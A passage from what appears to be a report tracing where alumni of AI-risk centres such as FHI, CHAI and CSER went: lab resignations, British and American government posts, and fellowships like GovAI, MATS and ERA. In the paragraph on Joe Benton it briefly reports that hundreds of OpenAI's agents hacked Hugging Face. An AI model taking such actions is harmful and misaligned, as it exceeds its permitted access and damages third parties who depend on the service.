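The closest thing to a reply to Bengio's appeal came a month before it, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9, 2026, and warned that the AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger kept his job, and Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were staying publicly agreed.

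*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Coxon had resigned over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. (Dan Hendrycks, a CHAI alumnus, directs the nonprofit that publishes their newsletter.) Since Hubinger agreed with Coxon, he and Bengio probably hold similar views of the danger, but they disagree about what someone who sees it should do. If Anthropic has no plan, Bengio could take this as proof that its safety staff aren't achieving enough, while Hubinger could take it as a reason to stay and write one.

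Coxon described his former colleagues' reasons less kindly. In an interview that Bengio quotes, he spoke of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Coxon had left, so the people who stayed might not recognize themselves in his account. But the attitude he describes isn't irrational, since a researcher who can't stop the race may have no better option than to make one part of it safer.

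Others have joined a lab knowing the arguments for and against doing so. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, which had funded both FHI and CHAI, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude and the written principles behind it. That work affects how an AI system behaves fairly directly, and no outside organization could offer it. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025) discusses whether people who care about safety should work at AI companies. Carlsmith was speaking only for himself, but he notes that he showed the post to both employers' communications staff before publishing it. This is relevant when weighing what lab employees write about their own labs, although Hubinger's reply suggests that some of them can be very blunt.

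Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, the independent evaluator where CHAI's Lawrence Chan works. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every frontier company put too little into safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and thinks Anthropic had avoided anything as severe partly through luck. Since he worked on Anthropic's safety team, his view is evidence that good safety staff are not enough to keep a company out of trouble.

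Much of this dispute depends on whether one researcher leaves or many do. If a single alignment researcher leaves, the company will probably hire a replacement, who may be less skilled or less worried. If most of them left together, the company might have to slow down, or it might carry on with fewer people checking its models. Bengio's appeal would work best if many people acted on it at once, but each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. The companies' leaders reason in much the same way about their rivals.

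Lab employees can also influence the public debate by leaving. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's resignation, helped by calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies. People listened to him partly because he had worked at Anthropic. A center that places people in labs may therefore affect the debate years later, when some of them quit. But each person can resign from a lab in protest only a few times, and the attention may not last.

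Whether it is better to work inside a lab or outside probably depends on the job. Brundage thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to be better done outside, because policy advice depends on independence. Safety researchers benefit more from being inside, where they can study models before release and change how the company trains them. By this reasoning, Dafoe would have more reason than Shah to leave Google DeepMind, though Brundage also thought labs needed some people inside to argue for good policies.

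## Careers in government and think tanks

People from the centers have also worked on AI policy in governments and think tanks, and a few have reached very senior posts. As with lab careers, it is easier to establish what jobs they held than what they changed. Governments rarely explain who persuaded whom, and ministers thanking a departing adviser have reason to overstate the adviser's contribution.

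### Jade Leung in the British government

Of the nine people in the 2017 photograph of FHI's governance program, Leung has gone furthest in government.

| Period | Post | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to about 2021 | Head of research and partnerships at GovAI, then part of FHI | Helped found and lead the program |
| 2021–2023 | Governance lead at OpenAI | Led the company's governance team |
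| After OpenAI, until September 2026 | Chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute (AISI) | Built up its technical research |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | AI adviser to the prime minister | Advised on the benefits and effects of advanced AI |
| From October 2026 | Vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce | Gives strategic advice on safety and security |

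According to GovAI's *Jade Leung* page, she helped found and lead the organization while it was part of FHI. She, Dafoe, Garfinkel and Flynn, all of whom are in the photograph, wrote the windfall clause proposal with two others. Her dates at OpenAI come from National Technology News' *UK government appoints former OpenAI executive as new AI adviser*, which describes her roles there as governance and policy. No official account credits her with a particular decision at the company.

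The AI Security Institute, where Leung works, tests leading AI systems before their release, tells officials in Britain and allied countries about new capabilities and risks, and has given out more than £15 million in research grants. It describes itself as a startup inside government. When Leung became Vice-Chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said that she had played a leading role in setting up the institute and had helped build its research program.

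Her research was close to this job. The two papers that GovAI features on her page are *Frontier AI Regulation*, which argues that society must manage the risks of the most capable models proactively, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. Testing models for extreme risks is a large part of AISI's work, so she had worked on the institute's central task before she helped to build it. But both papers date from 2023, about two years after she left FHI, so OpenAI and her co-authors may have contributed as much to them as her old colleagues in Oxford did.

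The job of prime minister's adviser was much broader. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) states that Leung would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and divide her time between Downing Street and AISI. She was to help Britain prepare for the effects of "transformative AI" and use the technology for economic growth. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons. Markson's headline, like the one in National Technology News, identifies her by her time at OpenAI and leaves out Oxford. The government may have valued her experience at a lab more than her years at FHI, although FHI had probably helped her get the lab job.

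Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building AISI, securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine, and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centers. Only the work on AISI was closely related to what she had studied at FHI. An adviser has to pursue the prime minister's priorities as well as her own, and many of his concerned growth.

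Her new posts give her less authority. The civil servant Ollie Ilott leads the taskforce she advises, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). She doesn't run AISI either, and its two directors signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that November. GovAI's team page, though accurate about most people, still gave her old titles that month and so overstated her current position.

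### Jason Matheny and the American route

Jason Matheny's is the most senior American career commonly traced to FHI, but the evidence for that link is thin. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he supplied to Congress, and CSET's *Jason Matheny* page both mention a job at "Oxford University" before he joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, but neither names FHI. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), a long profile of him, doesn't mention Oxford.

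The profile gives a different account of how he came to work on extreme risks. As a student in Chicago, he read a World Bank report estimating that vaccine-preventable diseases killed about 2.5 million people a year, which helped persuade him to go into public health. Several years later, he was working on HIV prevention in India when he heard that scientists had made polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and now it seemed someone might eventually recreate it in a basement. He read whatever he could find on the subject and wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's internal think tank. Marshall invited him to meet in Washington, which introduced him to national security.

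Matheny then joined IARPA to work on detecting biological weapons. He later ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise, where he oversaw an experiment that combined tens of thousands of ordinary people's predictions about world events. He became IARPA's director in 2015 and co-led the White House's 2016 plan for AI research. After leaving government, he became the founding director of CSET, the Georgetown think tank. In 2021 he joined the White House to lead policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND. RAND's *Leadership* page still listed him in that post in 2026.

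The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) stayed in touch with Jason Matheny. According to its *US IARPA Director Jason Matheny visits*, he came to Oxford while he ran IARPA and discussed biosecurity, AI safety and policies for reducing existential risk with FHI researchers. He clearly shares FHI's main concern. When RAND asked what he hoped people would remember him for, he said "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". But by his own account, the turning points came in a Chicago library and an HIV program in India. FHI may have sharpened his ideas or introduced him to people who shared them, but it doesn't seem to have started his career in government.

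Jason Matheny's path could still have mattered for others from FHI, since he went on to run CSET and RAND, which both hired people to study AI. The clearest case is Ashwin Acharya, the research scholar who went to CSET and later worked with RAND. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011, is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, according to GovAI. It isn't clear that Matheny had anything to do with hiring either man. The two are also a tiny part of RAND, which does large amounts of work on health, education and the armed forces.

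### Helen Toner and Paul Christiano

Two other people often appear in accounts of FHI's influence on American policy, but neither seems to have been on its staff.

Helen Toner is interim executive director of CSET, the center Matheny founded, and sits on GovAI's board. Her clearest connection to FHI is the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which she wrote with Brundage, Avin and others. Many of her co-authors worked outside FHI, and there is no sign that FHI ever employed her, so her career shows close ties between the organizations but not how FHI affected its staff.

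Christiano was formally a research associate of FHI, which is how Filan (2021) introduced him in a podcast interview, but his job was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. Before that, he had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. He doesn't belong in the Berkeley count either. He finished a doctorate there in 2017, about a year after CHAI opened, but CHAI doesn't list him as an alumnus.

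In April 2024 NIST (2024), the US government's standards agency, announced that Paul Christiano would help it evaluate frontier models and advise on reducing their risks. He had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments, which Leike also worked on. He had also started a project to evaluate frontier models that later became METR. By August 2026, MATS's *Paul Christiano* page described him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center and technical adviser to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His relevant experience came almost entirely from OpenAI and his own nonprofit, so nothing in this record depends on FHI.

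### The eleven authors of *Future Proof*

The British side is a better test, because a whole group of people put their names to a set of policy proposals before anyone knew where their careers would lead. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) argued that the UK had an opportunity to become much more resilient to extreme risks. It was published in June, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and its authors came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), FHI and CSER.

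| Author | Latest post with a source |
|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Vice-chair of AISI and adviser to the AI Taskforce (from October 2026) |
| Jess Whittlestone | Senior adviser on AI policy, CLTR (November 2026) |
| Markus Anderljung | Principal researcher, GovAI (November 2026) |
| Haydn Belfield | CFI, Cambridge (July 2025); current post unclear |
| Sophie Dannreuther | Research affiliate, CSER (January 2025); main job unclear |
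| Cassidy Nelson | Head of biosecurity policy, CLTR (undated) |
| Toby Ord | FHI (February 2022); the institute has since closed |
| Angus Mercer | CLTR (February 2022) |
| Gregory Lewis | FHI (2021) |
| Piers Millett | None after the report |
| Sam Hilton | None after the report |

Of the eleven, only Leung, Whittlestone and Anderljung have posts confirmed for late 2026, one in government, one at a think tank and one at a research nonprofit. None of the eleven is known to work at a frontier lab now, though Leung used to. The gaps in the record are large enough that several of the others could be in government or have left policy. Dannreuther's entry is especially uninformative because CSER gave her only an affiliate title.

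CLTR hired Whittlestone as its head of AI policy in 2022. GovAI now lists her as a senior adviser at CLTR and Hamish Hobbs as CLTR's director of AI policy, so she has probably handed over the day-to-day running of the team she built.

Nelson and Whittlestone both joined CLTR after writing the report with its staff, and the contacts they made may well have led to both jobs. CLTR was small and new, so it had strong reasons to hire people it had already worked with. For these two, Oxford and Cambridge may have been most useful as places where a think tank's founders would look for co-authors.

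### Whether the report changed policy

Sandberg reports that the Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned *Future Proof* favorably in a speech. In February 2022, three people from the same circle followed it with a shorter paper on the government's planned resilience strategy (Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022), in *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*). The paper also covered AI and biosecurity. Less than two years later, Britain had an institute for testing advanced AI, and one of the eleven people who wrote *Future Proof* soon became its chief technology officer.

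The report's broad aim matches the government's later policy. The report called for Britain to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI, before a disaster happened. AISI tests models before companies release them, so that officials can learn about dangerous capabilities early. Leung's involvement in both may suggest that the report led to the policy, but it does not prove it.

The order of events makes that doubtful. AISI opened a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when governments were suddenly interested in AI. Leung was working for OpenAI for much of the time in between. The government might well have created something similar without *Future Proof*. She probably had more influence on how much technical research the institute did itself, whom it hired and what it tested for than on its creation. Her paper on evaluating models for extreme risks is more relevant to those questions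 than *Future Proof*, a general report on national resilience.

Convincing evidence that a report influenced a government decision would be a recommendation so specific that officials were unlikely to think of it themselves, and a later document tracing the decision to the report. Concern about AI isn't specific enough, because by 2023 many people with no connection to Oxford or Cambridge shared it.

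The report was part of a long effort to reach officials. In 2014 Ord and his FHI colleague Nick Beckstead wrote a chapter on existential risk for the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser. In 2017 Belfield and five others wrote a report on existential risk and diplomacy after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. Sandberg lists eight people from FHI, including Ord, Lewis and Nelson, whom Parliament invited to present. Ord advised the office of the UN secretary-general, and a British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly.

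These contacts could have influenced policy slowly, by making a strange idea familiar. An official who had read the 2014 chapter might have taken the warnings of 2023 more seriously. Sandberg thinks that many of FHI's topics were once sneered at and are now a normal part of debate, but he admits that FHI was often not the only early actor and that others did most of the work of building some of these fields. This sort of influence doesn't require anyone to change jobs, so if it was important, following careers will miss much of FHI's effect on policy.

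### The criticism of a closely connected network

Some critics think these people had too much influence. They argue that a small group with the same funders and the same worries got unusual access to governments just as AI policy was taking shape.

In London, the criticism focused on Rishi Sunak's government. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the power of technology companies, argues that existential risk became the main focus of discussion in 2023 and often drew attention away from the many material harms of corporate control of AI. In its view, this also distracted from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. It cites Laurie Clarke's *Politico* article *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*.

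Criticism in Washington focused on effective altruism, a movement that had close ties to FHI. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes "a small army of adherents" who, with backing from technology billionaires, had come to dominate how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. It reports that some observers compared the movement to a cult. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* makes a similar complaint. It also cites a report in the technology news site *VentureBeat* of a brewing staff mutiny at NIST over a "leading AI doomer", apparently Christiano. NIST later announced his role anyway.

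The complaint continued well beyond 2023. Fortune (2025) covered a dispute over the movement's funding that involved David Sacks, an investor then advising the White House on AI. One critic in the article said Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and that leaders across the political spectrum also thought AI posed unprecedented risks.

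Some of these critics want conflicting things from government. AI Now wants stricter regulation of the companies and thinks the focus on extinction makes that harder. Sacks comes from venture capital, which has more to lose from strict rules.

Parts of the criticism are clearly right. Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both CHAI and FHI. GovAI's board includes Toner, who runs CSET, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI, CSER and CFI in turn. Another board member, Jeffrey Ding, published an early study at FHI of China's AI abilities. The same few people are often one another's co-authors, employers and trustees.

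Sandberg writes that FHI's approach also favored "a form of advocacy once important insights came about", and that it tried to reach policymakers as well as academics. He describes field-building as convincing others that a topic matters, setting up organizations and directing money toward it. A critic could call this building a lobby, although FHI did it fairly openly and published most of its arguments.

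Recruitment probably made views within the network more alike. FHI's scholars program favored applicants who already cared about the long term, which was reasonable for an institute that existed to study it. But a government that hires several people from such programs may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, when the programs selected them partly for holding similar views.

The Daily Beast ridicules these people for thinking AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity", which misdescribes their views. FHI's main arguments could be mistaken, but they don't depend on AI becoming conscious. Its researchers argued that a very intelligent system needn't have good values, and that many different goals would give a system reasons to behave dangerously unless its designers prevented it.

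### How people from the network answer

Defenders of these appointments can point to the hiring process. RAND's trustees chose Matheny from more than 200 candidates, and by then he had run a government research agency and worked in the White House. It would be hard to argue that he got the job because of a stay at Oxford that RAND's profile doesn't mention. This defense is weaker for Leung's post in Downing Street, because the government's announcement doesn't mention a competition and prime ministers usually choose advisers they trust. Open hiring also can't remove every advantage, since a candidate who has written papers with an organization's staff knows what it is looking for.

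A stronger defense is that in 2023 and 2024, few people both understood how labs trained their most capable models and were willing to work for a government. Leung had led a team at OpenAI, and Christiano had helped invent one of the main methods for training language models. If governments had rejected everyone with ties to the AI-safety world, they would have had fewer qualified candidates and probably would have depended more on the labs for advice.

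But the people with this experience had often gained it at the companies. AISI tests leading labs' models and works with the labs to improve safety, and its technical head for about three years had come from OpenAI. Knowing how a lab works would have helped her ask better questions, but it could also have made her more sympathetic to a lab's difficulties than someone from a consumer group would have been. AI Now's worry about corporate power applies more directly to this risk than its worry about extinction.

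People in the network also disagree with each other more than the critics suggest. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Drexler published while he was at FHI, criticized much of AI-safety research for imagining AI as a single agent with its own goals. Drexler argued that companies were more likely to build a range of separate AI services, which could provide most of the benefits with less of the risk. FHI's surveys of AI experts found little consensus about when human-level AI would arrive. People who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do, as Bengio's appeal to lab staff and Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic show.

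This doesn't fully answer AI Now's criticism. Drexler, Bengio and Hubinger disagree about how to deal with very advanced AI, but all three think it deserves a great deal of attention. Someone who cares most about AI in hiring, policing or welfare would find few allies on either side of that disagreement. The Cambridge centers are a partial exception, since CFI's courses cover privacy, fairness and accountability.

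The critics also have trouble explaining the later shift toward deregulation. AI Now itself describes this shift in power and writes that any consensus on guardrails quickly fell apart. It gives the example of Sam Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety measure. If the network had dominated policy in Washington, it should have been able to prevent or at least slow this shift. The network seems to have had good access for a year or two, while politicians were alarmed and the companies were willing to cooperate, and much less power once either of those changed.

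Britain kept more of what it had built. AISI was still testing models at the end of 2026, under a different prime minister, but its leadership had become more varied. Adam Beaumont, its interim director that June, had been chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and by November de Zoete and Burnikell were in charge. Leung had helped to build an institution that could continue under other leaders, which is a more lasting kind of influence than access to the prime minister.

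## Organizations founded by alumni and the fellowships that followed

Several alumni of the four centers now train people for jobs in AI safety and governance, mostly at nonprofits. One of these nonprofits, GovAI, took in 81 fellows in 2025, more than the known alumni of CHAI (27) and CSER (29) combined, excluding interns. The centers' influence is far larger than their alumni lists suggest if they get credit for everyone their alumni train. However, some alumni joined programs that other people had started, and many trainees go through more than one program.

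### How GovAI left Oxford

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 as part of FHI. According to GovAI, it succeeded both FHI's Governance of AI Program and a research group at Yale that was a year older. Ben Garfinkel, now GovAI's director, was a founding member of the Yale group.

GovAI said it left Oxford in 2021 because Dafoe had the chance to take a senior role at DeepMind, though FHI's hiring freeze would have been reason enough. The university told GovAI that he couldn't hold both posts, and that the group would lose its status as an Oxford research center if he left for DeepMind. GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit, which it had already considered because a nonprofit would have much less administration and most of GovAI's members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Cambridge and Berkeley were more flexible, and let Henry Shevlin and Anca Dragan, respectively,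 keep their university posts while working at DeepMind.

GovAI separated from FHI gradually. When it relaunched, it was still in the same Oxford building as FHI, and Garfinkel was both GovAI's acting director and the head of FHI's AI governance team. GovAI's UK office didn't move to London until April 2025.

One reader of the 2021 announcement asked how an organization co-led by a DeepMind employee could do impartial research on regulating AI companies. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions, and it later added that it took no money from private companies. Dafoe's role also shrank. The announcement said he would co-lead GovAI, but at the relaunch he was its president in an advisory role, and by November 2026 he was an affiliate. GovAI still works closely with the companies and gives them feedback on their safety policies.

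### What GovAI trains people for

GovAI's main fellowship lasts three months. Fellows choose a research project, work on it under supervision, attend seminars and meet people already in the field. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 81 fellows across two London cohorts and the first Washington cohort, although the director's note in the same report gives 74. Another 15 people held one-year posts as research scholars, which share a name with FHI's two-year posts and offer similar freedom to choose projects. Some spent part of the year seconded to the British government or the OECD.

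The fellowship received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before. Fewer than one in 200 led to a place, compared with about one in 11 for FHI's summer fellowship in 2020. Many of the 18,000 probably had little chance of success. Even so, GovAI can fill its cohorts with people who already have strong records, and its *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* notice mentions senior officials, senior academics and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee among past fellows. A good job after the fellowship is therefore weaker evidence that the teaching helped than it would be for a less selective program.

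Fellows from 2025 have gone to AISI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks, while departing scholars went to AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Microsoft. GovAI doesn't say how many went to each employer. It reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the others are studying, working in temporary roles or working in other fields, among which GovAI counts technical AI safety. The 60% figure must come mainly from earlier cohorts, since the Washington fellows only started in October 2025.

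GovAI has also started to train people for work other than research. Its new Applied Track is for people with experience in areas where the field is short of people, such as communications, operations or fundraising. GovAI pays "entrepreneurs-in-residence" for a year and offers them $150,000 in seed funding to start an organization. Earlier alumni of its programs founded Trajectory Labs, which builds safety tests for frontier labs, and the Safe AI Forum, which holds international dialogues. Both are linked to FHI indirectly, through GovAI, and FHI had closed before GovAI created the entrepreneur-in-residence post.

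### Founders and employees from Berkeley

Five former PhD students of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) work at nonprofits that employ or train safety researchers. Only Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks founded theirs.

| Person | At CHAI | Organization | Role | What people learn there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | FAR.AI | Founder | Technical safety research |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety | Co-founder and director | Safety research and public communication |
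| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | FAR.AI | Head of community | Technical safety research |
| Lawrence Chan | Until 2023 | METR | Technical staff | Testing what AI models can do |
| Daniel Filan | Dates not listed | MATS | Research manager | Research under a mentor |

FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and METR mostly teach people by employing them. Someone who joins METR, for example, learns to evaluate models on the job. MATS, by contrast, exists mainly to train people.

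Gates and Chan had experience from outside CHAI's main line of work. Gates planned a Stanford postdoc on an ethnography of AI researchers, which would be useful preparation for managing a community of them. Chan worked at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, before joining METR.

METR has ties to CHAI beyond Chan's job. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was in CHAI's first group of interns in 2017. METR began as a project under her inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic for METR in 2026, also seems to have been a CHAI intern, in about 2021. But Barnes's summer at Berkeley can't explain much of what she did later, because she had many other influences. She worked as an assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist and as a researcher at OpenAI, and as a student at Cambridge she co-founded a society affiliated with CSER.

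Filan, by contrast, joined MATS when it was already growing quickly. Its first full-scale program had 31 fellows and seven mentors, and ran for five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Summer 2022* page. By 2026 a cohort had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's alumni survey. Research managers like Filan help fellows define and organize their projects. He may have improved dozens of projects, but most of the fellows would have come to MATS even if someone else had his job.

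Other people from the centers contribute to MATS part-time. Owain Evans, formerly of FHI, mentors fellows, and Alex Turner has also mentored them. Gleave and CHAI's Andrew Critch have spoken at its seminars. MATS also recruits able junior collaborators for the centers' alumni.

### ERA and its Cambridge origins

ERA is a fellowship in Cambridge for people who want to research AI risk. It began as part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, a university project that dates from April 2021 and involved both students and full-time organizers. In December 2022 the organizers moved the summer fellowship into a separate nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance, and the original initiative became a student group. ERA's announcement doesn't mention CSER or CFI, so it would be wrong to call the fellowship a spin-out of either. However, after Sarah Weiler finished her fellowship, CSER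 staff were among those who approached her about a joint project on nuclear risk.

The organizers wanted a less confusing name and the freedom to run the program in other cities. One reader replied that they should have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige. The organizers did keep it in the title of the 2023 fellowship, which suggests that the university's name still helped with recruiting after the program had separated from the university. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* page records a grant of £661,720, so ERA shares a major funder with FHI, CHAI and GovAI.

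In 2022 more than 60% of ERA's fellows were undergraduates, and the program covered subjects besides AI, such as biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war. The 24 people on ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* page all worked on AI. They included a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and someone who had spent a decade at Google. At least five had already done another fellowship or training course, and one of them, Jazon Szabo, had done two.

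ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page reports more than 200 fellows and names the employers of 27. Four are at GovAI, three at AISI and none at a frontier lab. ERA chose these 27 because they work on risks from advanced AI, so the list can't show what share of fellows stayed in the field. The list is also partly out of date, since it places Claire Dennis at GovAI but her profile on the same page says she has moved to Microsoft.

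An earlier set of profiles, from 2023, is more varied. Iyngkarran Kumar thought it "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position" without the fellowship. Charlie Harrison had spent the summer studying whether protests could slow AI development and wasn't sure he would stay in the field. Another fellow hoped for a career in climate risk. ERA warned that the profiles weren't a representative sample or proof of its impact. They do show that some fellows leave with a better idea of their options but without a job in AI safety.

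### Clay's count of fellowship alumni

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is a wider count, covering nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. He went through 647 LinkedIn profiles by hand and recorded which other fellowships each person had done. Most of the fellowships focus on research, though Talos and Tarbell put more emphasis on placing people in jobs.

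| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

In all, 139 people (21.5%) had done more than one fellowship. Of these, 80 had done another one before and 72 had done another one after, so at least 13 had done both, for a total of three or more fellowships. ERA seems to prepare people for other programs, above all GovAI, with which it shares 13 fellows. MATS is more often the last fellowship people do.

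Clay thought so many second fellowships looked inefficient, because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. One reader disagreed, arguing that if a fellowship is a way to pay for a career change, some people will need three months and others six. Repeated fellowships might also mean there are too few permanent jobs, and Clay's figures can't show which explanation is right.

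Clay estimates that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He reports that about 30 people, or 4.5%, had jobs at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The total at labs, including safety teams, is higher.

These estimates are rough. Clay used AI tools to extract the jobs and had no formal definition of AI safety work, so he used his own judgment in each case. People who left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, which would make the 80% too high. Including current participants probably raises it further. The 21.5% is more likely to be too low, because people tend to leave less prestigious programs off their profiles and current participants haven't had time to do another fellowship. Clay admits that his choice of nine fellowships was somewhat arbitrary.

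### Short fellowships and long degrees

The new programs take many more people than the university centers do, for much less time.

| Program | People | Length | Supervision | Later in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 240 in summer and autumn 2026, if both cohorts were of similar size | 10–12 weeks, often extended by six months | At least an hour a week with a mentor, plus a research manager | 75% |
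| GovAI fellowship | 81 in 2025 | Three months | A supervised project | About 60% after a year |
| ERA | 24 in summer 2026, plus a winter cohort | Eight weeks (in 2023) | A mentor and a research manager | Unknown |
| CHAI alumni | About three leavers a year | Four to seven years for most PhDs | Thesis advisers | About half at frontier labs or nonprofits |
| FHI research scholars | 9 or 10 in each of the first two cohorts | Two years | An adviser every two weeks | Unknown |
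| CSER staff | 29 alumni by 2025 | Fixed-term research posts | Varied | Unknown |
| CFI part-time master's | About 65 planned for 2027 | Two years | Five dissertation meetings | Unknown |

The shares in the last column measure different things. MATS's figure covers alignment, transparency and security, while GovAI's covers only governance. An earlier 2026 announcement by MATS gave about 80% for safety and security, so the share may have fallen slightly, or MATS may have changed how it counts. For CHAI, 13 of the 27 known alumni are at frontier labs or nonprofits. Some of those at labs may not work on safety, and some of the professors do.

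The university centers are no longer a main route into the field by number of people. MATS takes in about 80 people for every one who leaves CHAI. FHI has closed, and the other three centers couldn't grow to the size of MATS without many more academic staff. CFI's master's course is large, but long-term risk is a small part of it.

The difference is smaller when measured by the time people spend. GovAI's 81 fellowships in 2025 added up to about 20 years of full-time work, roughly what CHAI's 21 graduate students do every year. MATS fellows receive at least about 12 hours of mentoring over a 12-week program. A doctoral student who met an adviser for an hour a week would get that much in the first term of a degree that lasts several years. About 80% of MATS fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts received one. The extension gives them six more months for a longer project, but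 their total time is still much shorter than a doctorate.

CHAI remains a serious route for people who want long training in technical research, and its graduates are more likely to be ready to supervise others. A short fellowship is better suited to someone who already has a skill and wants to apply it to AI risk. Many people do both. Johannes Treutlein went to MATS before starting his doctorate at CHAI, and graduate study is one of the main next steps for GovAI's fellows. The newer programs, where former students of the centers went to work, may therefore supply some of the centers' students.

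Cambridge has a similar overlap between master's courses and fellowships. Mia Baker finished a Cambridge master's in the ethics of AI shortly before she joined ERA's 2026 cohort, and she also held a Talos fellowship. Jai Patel, who credits CFI's master's course with helping him get a job at AISI, also appears on ERA's list of successful alumni. Both programs can reasonably mention him, but combining their lists would count his job twice.

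### One researcher, several credits

The overlap gets worse when a center also claims the people whom its alumni taught. Neel Nanda and Bilal Chughtai are a good example.

Nanda worked with Filan as a CHAI intern in about 2021, after earlier projects with Michael Cohen at FHI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind. Chughtai did a project that MATS lists under its summer 2022 cohort. He published it in 2023 with Nanda and CHAI's Lawrence Chan as *A Toy Model of Universality*, which tests whether different neural networks learn the same internal mechanisms when they train on the same task. The researchers trained small networks on a problem from algebra and found mixed evidence. The networks all used the same general method, but the details varied.

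Suppose that each organization counted everyone taught by someone it had taught, and that writing a paper together counts as teaching. Chughtai would then appear in these tallies five times:

- CHAI, through Filan and Nanda
- CHAI again, through Chan
- FHI, through Cohen and Nanda
- DeepMind, through Uesato and Nanda
- MATS, which ran the program

CHAI alone would count Chughtai twice, and it could count the same person a third time because Cohen is now a postdoc there. His co-authors may also have taught him very different amounts, which the author list can't show.

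The problem grows with each generation. If everyone has two teachers, a new researcher has two lines of training going back one generation, four going back two and eight going back three. Adding up the lines after three generations would count that researcher eight times. In a small field, many of those lines would lead back to the same few centers, which would look more productive every year even if they had stopped teaching.

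Simple lists can also count people twice, though the error is milder. The nine fellowships in Clay's table add up to 665 profiles, 18 more than his total of 647, presumably because some people appear under more than one fellowship. CHAI's page lists Turner as both an alumnus and a former intern, and Treutlein as both a current student and a former intern.

People are easy to count correctly if each person has one row listing every program they went through, but dividing the credit is harder. An equal split would give MATS, where Chughtai did the project, the same credit as FHI, where Nanda had once worked with someone else. A fairer rule would give most of the credit to the people and programs that worked directly with Chughtai, a small share to CHAI for having trained Chan and Nanda, and almost none to FHI.

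## Would they have gone anyway?

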